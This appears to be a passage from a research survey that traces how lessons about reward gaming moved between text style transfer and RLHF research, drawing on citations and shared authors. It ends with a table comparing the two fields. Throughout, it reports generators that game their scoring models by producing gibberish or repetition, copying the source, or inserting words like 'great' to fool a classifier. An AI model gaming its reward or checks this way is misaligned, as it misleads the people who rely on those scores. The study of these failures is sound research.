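The strongest link between the fields is the 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues, which separated three causes of reward gaming. Pang had earlier written the 2018 evaluation paper with Gimpel and the 2019 critique of style transfer evaluation. The last author, He He, had co-written *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), which prepared the Amazon data for style transfer and pointed out the imbalance behind the "game" trick.

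Both earlier papers anticipate parts of the 2022 argument. The evaluation paper showed that text could get a high classifier score even when its content was ruined. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* identified an accidental pattern in genuine labels, the second cause that Pang and colleagues describe. Shared authorship is enough for these lessons to count as inherited under the test.

However, Pang and colleagues don't cite either of the earlier papers or the one by Liu and colleagues. They write that reward gaming is "rarely concretely discussed" in conditional text generation, and briefly give the example of a 2017 negotiating program that ended up producing nonsensical sentences. They mention style transfer once, as a task that may have too few good reference texts for a KL penalty to work well.

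The word "rarely" allows for exceptions, but the Amazon experiment was an unusually concrete one, with word counts for both the reviews and the generator's outputs. It was also a close precedent for the 2022 paper's example of overused ellipses.

Pang and colleagues may have left out the style transfer results because they thought of them as problems of evaluation, which is how the 2018 paper presented them. They don't seem reluctant to cite their own research, since they cite several other papers by members of the team. They also leave out Ziegler and colleagues, whose gibberish was another concrete example, so they overlooked more than style transfer.

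They largely cite work from reinforcement learning and AI safety, including the 2020 summarization paper and the 2022 scaling laws. They say that reward gaming is familiar in those communities and that they want to alert text generation researchers to it. The paper therefore documents ideas moving from RLHF and safety research to text generation, even though two of its authors came from a part of text generation where the problem had already appeared.

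The test can miss a personal connection, as a smaller case shows. In 2020 Liu and colleagues suggested that newer measures such as BLEURT might make better content rewards. Two of BLEURT's creators, Sellam and Parikh, joined Pang's 2022 project, which found that a translation system trained on BLEURT became repetitive. Wieting and colleagues had reported repetition under a different learned similarity measure in 2019, but Pang and colleagues don't cite them. The two papers share no authors, so the lesson counts as found again. However, Gimpel, who wrote the 2018 evaluation paper with Pang, also co-wrote the 2019 paper. Pang could have heard about the result from him, and a reference list would not show it.

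### Common sources

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) influenced style transfer from the start. Pang and Gimpel cite the 2014 GAN paper and list several style transfer systems built on its idea. The early RLHF papers don't cite it. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model because they expected it to become unreliable as the policy's text changed. They planned to collect labels in batches in future, and cited a 2016 study of dialogue that had reached similar conclusions. Retraining the scoring model therefore seems to have developed separately in the two fields. Pang and colleagues brought the two versions together in 2022 by listing both an adversarial discriminator and repeated human labelling as possible remedies.

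Research on adversarial examples is a clearer common source. Wang and colleagues took their method of editing latent codes from it in 2019. Bukharin and colleagues, who searched for a reward model's mistakes in 2025, compared their method with older attacks on text classifiers. Both groups started out knowing that an optimizer can find inputs that a trained model misjudges, so their findings are parallel.

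The citations don't support treating Goodhart's law, the adage about measures that become targets, as the source of everything in both fields, though it is the obvious candidate. Pang and colleagues trace reward gaming to Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, and Kwa and colleagues named their catastrophic case after him. But Pang and Gimpel, Liu and colleagues, Ziegler and colleagues, and Stiennon and colleagues don't cite him. The adage is so widely known that it may have influenced them anyway, but there is no evidence that it led anyone to look for these failures.

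*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, discussed reward hacking at length. Its ideas reached RLHF more through its authors than through citations. Amodei and Christiano, who both worked on it, later co-wrote the 2019 and 2020 papers, neither of which cites it. Schulman, another co-author, co-wrote the scaling laws paper. The style transfer papers of 2018 and 2020 don't cite it and share no authors with it. It was therefore a source for RLHF, and later for Pang and colleagues, but probably not for style transfer.

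### From RLHF back to rewriting

Once RLHF was established, researchers working on text rewriting began to adopt its methods. The clearest evidence comes from attacks on text classifiers, which use nearly the same objective as style transfer. Roth and colleagues use a KL penalty and cite Ziegler and colleagues as its source. Kassem and Saad also combine PPO with a KL penalty. In style transfer itself, *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) trains its generator with PPO on style scores.

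The penalty did not remove the need to watch for gaming. Roth and colleagues still had to write a rule against added words such as "however", four years after Liu and colleagues described a similar trick with "great".

Pang and Gimpel credit the cycle loss they use for round-trip training to a system for disguising authorship, to image generation, and to back-translation, a machine translation technique. Translation researchers who rewarded round trips in 2026 were probably developing an idea from their own field, not borrowing one from style transfer.

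### Lesson by lesson

For each lesson, the table compares the earliest clear statement among these works with its counterpart in the other field. The style transfer date may be the later of the two.

| Lesson | Style transfer and related rewriting | RLHF and related reward training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high automatic score can accompany bad text | Pang and Gimpel, 2018 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, citing summarization research | Found again |
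| Copying the source can look like success | Pang and Gimpel, 2018 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Found again |
| A generator can exploit a fixed scoring model | *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, March 2019; again by Liu and colleagues, 2020 | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Found again in both fields |
| The last version in training may not be the best | Pang and Gimpel, 2018 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Found again, with a different cause |
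| Training can amplify an accidental pattern in correct labels | *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, 2018, for the pattern; Liu and colleagues, 2020, for the exploit | Pang and colleagues, 2022 | Pattern inherited through a shared author, without credit; exploit found again |
| The scoring model should learn from the generator's new outputs | *Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus*, March 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, September 2019 | Found again |
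| An optimizer can find inputs that a scoring model misjudges | Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Bukharin and colleagues, 2025 | Parallel, through adversarial examples |
| A round trip can test whether content survived | Pang and Gimpel, 2018 | *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, 2026 | Probably parallel, through back-translation |
| A KL penalty can limit drift from a reference policy | Roth and colleagues, 2024 | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019, citing Jaques and colleagues | Inherited from RLHF |
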